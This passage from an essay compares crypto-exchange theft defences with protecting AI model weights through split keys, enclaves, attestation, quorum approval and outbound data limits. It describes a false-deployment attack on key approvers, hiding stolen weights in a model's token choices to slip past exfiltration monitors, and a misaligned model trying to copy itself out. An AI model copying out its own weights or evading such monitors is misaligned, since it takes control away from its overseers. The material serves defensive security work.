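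Freezing stolen money does not return it to its owner. Tether can destroy blocked tokens and issue new ones to the victim, and it had returned about $1.2 billion this way after earlier incidents. Circle's contract has no such function. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture action on 23 November for over $1.1 billion of the stolen coins. It also said the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, but it did not give separate amounts for each. Binance has not confirmed how much it has received.

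The chances of recovering the rest are falling. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reported that Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin by 7 November. Two weeks later, the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that combine several people's payments to make each one harder to follow. About $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reported on 27 November that the launderers were also using THORChain, although the FBI had urged THORChain not to help them. Its operators could halt trading, as they did in May, but that would also shut out every other customer.

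### How much money belongs in automated wallets

Binance's emergency fund held $1 billion, and its co-chief executive Richard Teng said the company would cover the rest of the loss from its own resources, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). Even if Binance recovers all $2.85 billion of the frozen money, the remaining loss would be about three and a half times the fund, an amount few other exchanges could pay.

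One way to choose a limit is to work backwards from the fund. If regaining control takes 3 hours and 46 minutes, as it did at Binance, a $1 billion fund covers a theft of up to $265 million an hour from all wallets combined, less whatever the hot wallets already hold.

One reason to keep a larger balance in a hot wallet is that customers expect withdrawals within minutes. Another is security, because a smaller hot wallet needs more frequent refills from a cold wallet, and people must sign each one. Bybit's signers were approving such a refill when attackers deceived them. A contract that can only send a fixed amount per hour to one hot wallet avoids most of the risk that signers will be deceived, because nobody has to approve each refill.

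After the theft, Coinbase, a rival exchange, reassured its customers about its cold storage. Regulators have also tended to focus on the share of coins kept offline. Japan has required exchanges since 2020 to keep at least 95% of customers' coins in cold wallets or equally secure storage, and Hong Kong's 2023 guidelines set the minimum at 98%. But a percentage permits larger losses as an exchange grows. Under a 95% rule, an exchange holding $130 billion for its customers could keep $6.5 billion in hot wallets.

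Japan's law deals with this better through a second requirement, that exchanges match customers' hot-wallet coins with coins of their own. This ties the amount at risk to what the company can repay. The country's financial regulator added a broader cybersecurity policy for exchanges in April 2026, six months before the Binance theft. Rules about hot wallets would not have helped Bybit, because its entire loss came from a cold wallet.

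## What splitting a key can protect when the secret is an AI model

AI developers also guard a secret that thieves can copy, the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, so their files can take up terabytes, while a cryptocurrency wallet's private key takes up 32 bytes.

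A developer could use a split key to protect the file that stores a model's weights and to control which machines may open it. The key no longer protects the weights once a machine has opened the file, because the chips that run the model work on the decrypted weights.

### Encrypting the file and splitting the key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a common way to protect stored model weights. The paper is a reference design, not an account of what Anthropic runs.

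The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, a random number typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that stays inside a key management service. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key can be stored together in ordinary cloud storage. A machine that needs the model sends the service a request to unwrap the data key, which the service allows or denies according to its policy. To change the master key, the developer rewraps the data key without having to re-encrypt terabytes of weights.

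The paper keeps the master key whole, but a developer could split it using the method behind threshold RSA signatures. Suppose the data key is 5 and the developer wraps it by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, which gives 26. The master key that reverses this is 7. Three holders have the shares 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7, and each raises 26 to the power of their own share:

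26¹ mod 33 = 26, 26² mod 33 = 16, 26⁴ mod 33 = 25

Multiplying the three results recovers the data key:

26 × 16 × 25 mod 33 = 5

Nobody assembled the master key. A real system would use far larger numbers and could let any three of five holders take part.

However, the holders' combined result must stay secret, unlike a threshold signature, which is meant to be published. The result is the complete data key, and anyone who learns it can decrypt every copy of the file. The holders should therefore encrypt their partial results so that only the approved machine can combine them.

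### One model from storage to serving

In the reference design, the approved machine runs the model inside an enclave, an area whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the computer. The table lists where an intruder could find something readable as one model moves from training to serving.

| Stage | Where the data key is readable | Where the weights are readable |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It does not exist yet | Memory of the training machines, and any unencrypted saved copies |
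| Encryption | The machine that encrypts the file | The same machine |
| Storage | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Key release | The key service if it unwraps the key centrally, then the enclave | Nowhere |
| Loading | The enclave | The enclave |
| Serving | The enclave, unless its software erases the key | Memory of the AI chips |

Splitting the master key protects the weights in storage and controls the key's release. It does not protect the weights during training or encryption, when they are still readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the readable copy after encryption, or training the model inside an enclave as well. They also warn that insecure backups can defeat the whole arrangement.

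Loading a model can expose its unencrypted weights in one place or two. Some AI chips can decrypt the weights themselves, so the main processor only passes along data it can't read. In other designs, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the chip, which gives an intruder a second place to find them unencrypted. Large models also run on many chips joined by fast connections, and the reference design doesn't cover the security of those connections.

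A thief who copies the encrypted file can't read it immediately, but can keep it in case someone later steals the key or breaks the encryption. Changing the master key doesn't help against this thief if the data key stays the same.

### Why a running model needs readable weights

A model answers a request by repeatedly multiplying its weights by numbers that represent the text. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it is not mature enough to serve a model at the scale and speed required.

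In principle, several servers could each hold a share of a model's weights and run the model together, as MPC signers do with a key, but this would take far more computation than signing. ECDSA signers have to multiply only a few secrets per signature, whereas a large model may need hundreds of billions of multiplications for each word it generates. The servers could avoid most of the joint work by revealing intermediate results to one another, but with enough of those results each server could work out the weights.

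A signing key can be used to sign transactions without ever existing in one place, but the weights of a commercial model must be readable in the chips' memory while the model is running.

### What the quorum should approve

If a developer asked people to approve every release of the data key, the requests would soon overwhelm them. If 2,000 servers each restart once a week, the key holders receive about 286 requests a day, or one every five minutes, and would probably stop checking them. It is more practical for a quorum to approve an enclave program once, after which the key service automatically releases the data key to machines that prove they are running it.

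An attacker will then target the service's policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights there, and edits the policy to grant themselves access. A split master key would stop this only if the shares were outside that account and each holder enforced the policy separately. If one account controls every holder's server, an attacker needs to compromise only that account.

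For particularly risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline until a machine needs to load the weights. This leaves an intruder less time to make requests, but it works better for a model used by a few researchers than for one that serves customers all day.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

Jang explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that on an ordinary server, the model's weights in memory can be read by the operating system, the cloud provider's administrative tools, and the hypervisor, which divides one computer among several virtual machines. An enclave blocks their access by isolating its memory and disabling debugging features. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, but newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from MIRI, a research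 institute that works on AI risk.

Remote attestation lets a key service check an enclave before trusting it with the data key:

1. The hardware calculates hashes of the software as the enclave starts.
2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair, and the hardware signs a document containing the hashes and the public key.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved programs.
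4. If they match, the service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can read it.

The AI chip must be verified as well, since the weights end up on it. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system that requires proof from both an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, each signing with a key that its maker burned into the hardware. That system protects users' messages. Cohere's enclave service also aims to keep prompts and responses unreadable to everyone involved in running it, according to the company's *Security Model*. A company can therefore truthfully advertise confidential inference without hiding the weights from its own staff.

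When a master key is split, each holder should verify the attestation document independently. If one server verifies it and tells the others to proceed, an intruder on that server can get them all to release the key.

### What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation identifies the program that is running but doesn't show that the program is safe. The chipmaker Nvidia sells hardware for attestation, and its *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that the design does not cover, including vulnerable code inside the protected machine, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues) and physical attack.

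Developers can reduce some of these risks. If the enclave program always compiles to an identical file, each key holder can build it from the source code and compare hashes before approving it. Holders also have to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker can start a retired program with a known flaw, pass attestation legitimately, receive the data key and exploit the flaw.

Physical attacks are now harder to dismiss. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. Every honest key holder would then accept the same forged attestation document, so adding holders would help only if some also checked something else, such as whether the request came from a known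 machine in the developer's data centre.

### From RAND's advice to the laboratories' controls

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, sets out five levels of protection. The top two, SL4 and SL5, cover attackers ranging from leading state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing, when available, for models that need this protection, provided that the enclave resists physical attacks, generates and stores the encryption key itself, and runs code that was audited and signed in advance.

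Nvidia's documentation excludes physical attacks, so its design does not meet the first condition on its own. The second condition fits poorly with a quorum of people holding shares on hardware devices, because no person is supposed to have the key. A developer could instead split the master key among enclaves in different organizations. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the developer would then have to make sure that a single power cut didn't erase all the shares.

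RAND also said robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would require help from the national security community, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of a 2026 Anthropic announcement.

Developers have since added many controls without claiming to have reached that level. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights. The company's February 2026 risk report describes ten of the main ones and says they cannot stop sophisticated insiders (defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights) or nation-state attackers with new methods. Its August report said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary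 on rud.is.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers similar ground in less detail. The table compares what the two companies have disclosed.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A second employee approves access to weights | Multi-party approval |
| Outbound data | Bandwidth limits, and computing clusters that block outbound traffic by default | Restricted by default where models run |
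| Encryption of weights | Not among the ten controls | In storage and in transit |
| Enclaves | Co-wrote the 2025 design, but not among the ten controls | Not listed |
| Split master key | Not among the ten controls | Not listed |

Anthropic added the default block on outbound traffic during a security drive that began in April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. That should help against an intruder who steals one engineer's login, since fewer logins give access to the weights.

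In its May 2026 roadmap, Anthropic doubted that a more ambitious change, isolated networks, would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

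### Limits on outbound data

Bandwidth limits take advantage of the one respect in which weights are easier to guard than a signing key, which is their size. A model with a trillion numbers at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Through a connection limited to 10 million bits per second, copying it would take

16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days

At a billion bits per second, the transfer would take about four and a half hours. These rates are illustrative because Anthropic does not publish its limits. A thief with access to the readable weights could round each number to four bits, which would cut the 18.5 days to under five but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

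The data key, by contrast, is small enough to pass through any such bandwidth limit in a fraction of a second. A thief who can already get the encrypted weights from storage outside the limit needs only the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that encrypted weights can be stored under weaker security than the enclave, which is reasonable as long as the key stays secret. A developer that relies on bandwidth limits as a second line of defence should keep the encrypted copies behind them too.

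### Two approvals are not a split key

These documents from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show either company using threshold custody for model weights. They don't rule it out, because Anthropic redacts parts of its reports and OpenAI says its list is not exhaustive.

Requiring a second employee's approval resembles a quorum of two, but ordinary access-control software usually enforces it. An administrator who can change that software, or an intruder with the administrator's account, may be able to remove the requirement. If the master key is split, the same intruder would still lack the other shares and could not unwrap the data key. This protects weights in storage, but it helps much less if the intruder can reach a server where the model is already running, and a developer with millions of users has many such servers.

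## Which custody lessons apply to AI model weights

Few authors have compared cryptocurrency custody with the protection of model weights, so most links between the two are inferences from the thefts. Chainscore Labs' *How to Architect a Multi-Sig for AI Model Updates* applies multisignature wallets to AI, but it covers who may change a model that runs on a blockchain. Controlling updates does not keep the weights secret.

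Work on both cryptocurrency custody and AI model security draws on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes custody reviews based on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to protect AI models against the most capable states. The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from AI laboratories.

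### A false deployment request

Signers at Bybit and Radiant approved payloads they would have refused if they had understood them. People who approve the release of a model's data key could make the same mistake.

Suppose a developer requires three of its five approvers to authorize any program that may receive the key. Attackers take over the web page where approvers read requests and replace a genuine request with their own at the moment of signing.

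| Field | What the approvers read | What their devices sign |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Routine deployment of serving software 4.2 | Not included |
| Program hash | 7c1e…40 | e95b…d3 |
| Machines | 200 servers in the main data centre | Any machine |
| Expiry | Seven days | None |

The attackers' program loads the weights and copies them to an ordinary disk. Each approver's device shows only a hash of the whole request, and three people approve it. The key holders then correctly follow their instructions by confirming that there are three valid approvals, checking that a genuine enclave is running the approved program, and releasing the key.

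The custody lesson applies almost unchanged to weights, though the problem may be worse. A device can display a payment's recipient and amount, but it can't show in a few lines whether a program leaks data.

Approvers can catch this swap by independently comparing hashes, as Bybit's signers could have done, but they need to compile the reviewed source code themselves. This check fails if the attackers altered the source code, because every approver would then compile the same malicious program. RAND (2024) recommends waiting at least 24 hours before approving changes to the code through which people use the weights, so that several people can see and block them. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

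Attackers could also request an extra deployment of genuine software on machines they can physically reach. The hash would be correct, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with the code. As with a false payment request, an approver would have to check with the person who supposedly ordered the deployment.

Checking every program separately may still not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an intruder combines several authorized operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. They suggest that the AI chip's built-in software enforce an approved order of operations, but list whether this is feasible for ordinary workloads as an open question.

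### What the approvers have in common

Approvers who share an administrator, a vendor or a software build are not fully independent, whether they work at an AI developer or an exchange. Multichain's single cloud account and Chainflip's networking library would be just as dangerous in a system that held shares of a master key for model weights.

Some of the common causes come from otherwise good security practice. RAND recommends single sign-on, in which employees use one login system for everything, because it leaves attackers fewer targets. But if all five approvers approve requests through that system, an intruder who controls it can act as any three of them, so one compromise is enough to approve a request. The approvers need signing devices that the company's login administrators can't reset.

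AI assistants could create another common cause of failure, because one mistake by a model can mislead every approver who asks it to review a program. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, although their draft doesn't yet include specific defences against it. A developer would be unwise to let a model be the only reviewer of the software that guards its own weights.

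Both fields have similar advice about using more than one vendor. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each link between facilities. *Towards New Self-Custody Best Practices* (Seed Cat, 2026) puts losses from the Coldcard bug at over $100 million and proposes wallets that require both of two signatures. Bitcoin Magazine describes wallets that combine several vendors' products as an increasingly common recommendation.

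Using several suppliers helps in these cases because a thief has to defeat more than one product. It can have the opposite effect when a developer runs the same model on two makers' chips, since a thief can choose the weaker one. If each type has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

compared with 0.25% for a thief who has to break both.

A developer may have one copy of a model's weights for training, another for research and several for customers, plus backups. A strict quorum on one copy won't stop a thief who finds another behind an ordinary password, so the weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. RAND lists less secure copies among the ways to steal weights and recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy.

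RAND also calls for independent layers of security: two at its third level of protection, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Reviewers should test each layer as though all the others had failed. This comes close to measuring how many separate defenses an attacker would actually have to defeat, and custodians could test their signers the same way.

### A service that may request the key

At Binance, controlling the signing service gave as much power as holding the keys, because whoever controlled it could choose where the money went. A service that requests decryption of model weights is just as dangerous if it can also choose which program receives the data key.

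The lesson is weaker if the key holders release the key only to programs that a quorum has approved. Someone who hijacks the service can then start another copy of the model inside an enclave, but does not get the weights. This protection holds only if the approved program limits what users can request. RAND points out that if a function could return any single weight, someone could collect them all through repeated requests. For customers, it recommends an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output.

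The security firm Distrust (2025) advises people guarding high-value assets to assume that attackers control every networked computer and have compromised at least one member of the production team. On that assumption, the engineer who writes a serving program should not be able to approve it or change the key holders' rules.

Using the model may be enough for a hijacker. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Splitting the key does not prevent this, because the attackers use a model that is already running.

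### From capped payments to capped data

A custodian can cap hourly payments, and an AI developer can cap hourly outbound data. In both cases, the most a thief can take is the hourly cap multiplied by the number of hours before someone stops the theft.

A partial theft is less useful to someone stealing model weights than to someone stealing cryptocurrency, because a thief can spend a tenth of an exchange's coins but may have no use for a tenth of a model. RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be much use, though it warns that a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. A developer that stops a transfer early may therefore lose almost nothing of value.

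The table extends the earlier calculation for a 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will copy only four bits of each weight, and to plan for a useful copy at least ten times smaller than the full file.

| Outbound limit | Full file, 2 TB | Four-bit copy, 0.5 TB | A tenth of the file, 0.2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
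| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 5% of the full file per year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The 5% limit, RAND's example for its fourth level of protection, comes to about 25,000 bits per second across all connections. If the developer calculated the 5% from the smallest useful copy, as RAND's advice implies, the limit would be about 2,500 bits per second. At four characters per token (a short piece of text), that is about 78 tokens a second, enough for one or two conversations.

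This helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about rate limits. A limit this low could suit a model that a few researchers use, but not one with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware limits on outbound data for models used internally, and they acknowledge that these limits work only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers to save bandwidth.

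Limits on individual accounts have the same weakness as limits on individual wallets. RAND suggests giving approved researchers 1 gigabyte of output a month each, with at most 50 accounts. A thief using one account would need about 42 years to send out the four-bit copy. An intruder who controlled all 50 would need ten months, so the developer also needs a limit on total output across accounts.

Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary when it announced them in May 2025. It said its systems could block a transfer if traffic was unusual, and that it hoped to eventually make the limits low enough that it could detect a theft before the thief finished.

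A model's answers still have to reach customers, and a thief can hide data in them. The model usually has several plausible next words, so an intruder who controls the server can choose among them to encode the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate server. The random choices in an untampered answer come from a known starting number, so the second server can reproduce nearly all of them and flag those that don't fit. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the test cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. By the paper's estimate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

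Such tests protect small secrets much less well. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that a related test failed to detect some attacks within 250 responses when they hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit data key would need

256 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 8,500 tokens

or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The four-bit copy of the weights would need about 133 trillion tokens. Splitting the master key does not help if the complete data key is still in the server's memory, so the serving program should erase it once the model has loaded.

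Some of a developer's other secrets are also too small for a data limit to protect. A later RAND report warns that insights into how to build better models can leak through conversations or visible screens.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Stolen coins leave the owner's wallet, and anyone can see where they go. A month after the Bybit theft, Ben Zhou announced that the thieves had converted 86.29% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, according to the Wilson Center. Issuers and exchanges can also freeze some coins, as they did with 44% of Binance's loss.

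A developer has no comparable remedy for stolen weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place and creates no public record, and no issuer can block the copy. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, notes that developers who publish a model's weights cannot withdraw access, because people who have downloaded them can pass them on. NTIA was discussing deliberate releases, but the same is true once a thief shares a stolen copy. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had irreversibly leaked by 2024.

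A developer may not find out that its model weights have been stolen. At Ronin, a customer's failed withdrawal revealed the theft after six days, but a model keeps working normally for customers after someone copies its weights. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use and raising an alarm if anyone opens the copy, though many experts doubt that such traps work. A developer has more reason than a custodian to spend its money on prevention, since it may have no chance to respond to a theft.

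Slowing a thief down helps AI developers more than it helps cryptocurrency custodians. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it, whereas a stolen bitcoin doesn't become obsolete. Obsolescence reduces commercial losses more than it reduces misuse, because a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better model replaces it.

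### Why the ECDSA flaws matter less

The attacks on GG18 and GG20 are poor evidence against splitting a data key. They exploited the way signers multiply two secrets without revealing either, a step that decryption doesn't require.

A developer could use much simpler mathematics than a custodian. Custodians can't safely pool the shares of a signing key on one machine, but the enclave that serves a model has to receive the complete data key anyway. The developer could therefore split the data key itself with ordinary secret sharing, and each holder could check the enclave and then send it a share directly. The enclave would reassemble the key, load the model and erase the key. The holders would need new shares for each model's data key, which is little extra work if there are only a few models.

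Even simple secret sharing can fail. Trail of Bits found libraries that gave the entire secret to a participant with a specially chosen ID. An AI developer who used such a library to protect weights would have the same vulnerability. Handling participants' IDs carefully, installing security updates promptly and keeping the shares on separate machines are as useful for protecting weights as for protecting coins.

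### Whether thieves would want the weights

Thieves have good reasons to prefer coins to model weights. They can spend coins or exchange them for other currencies, whereas stolen weights are harder to sell because every buyer can make copies and undercut the seller. The large number of cryptocurrency thefts is therefore weak evidence about how often people will try to steal weights. The thefts are better evidence about methods, since a fake job interview can compromise an AI engineer as easily as a wallet engineer.

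States may want weights for reasons other than money. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They think rival states would have strong incentives to obtain models that can automate AI research, or to stop others from having them. A high quorum could make such sabotage easier. In a 3-of-5 scheme, destroying three shares would stop the developer from decrypting its stored weights, unless it could recover the key another way.

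Running a stolen model also takes expensive hardware, so it is much less useful to a lone thief. But this would not deter a government or company that already has AI chips. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Although these figures are old, the gap between them shows why a copy can be valuable to someone who can afford to run a model but not to train one.

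Well-equipped rivals may find distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, easier than stealing weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If the accusation is right, demand for these capabilities is strong. Splitting a key does not prevent distillation, because the rival needs only the model's answers.

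A more serious objection is that some insiders already work with readable weights. Even RAND's third level of protection, which is meant to stop insider threats, allows up to 50 people direct access on an isolated network. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit total access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Requiring a quorum to release the key would not stop anyone from misusing a model they can already access. It would stop a storage administrator who can copy the encrypted file but has no access to the running model, so its value depends partly on how many such people the developer employs.
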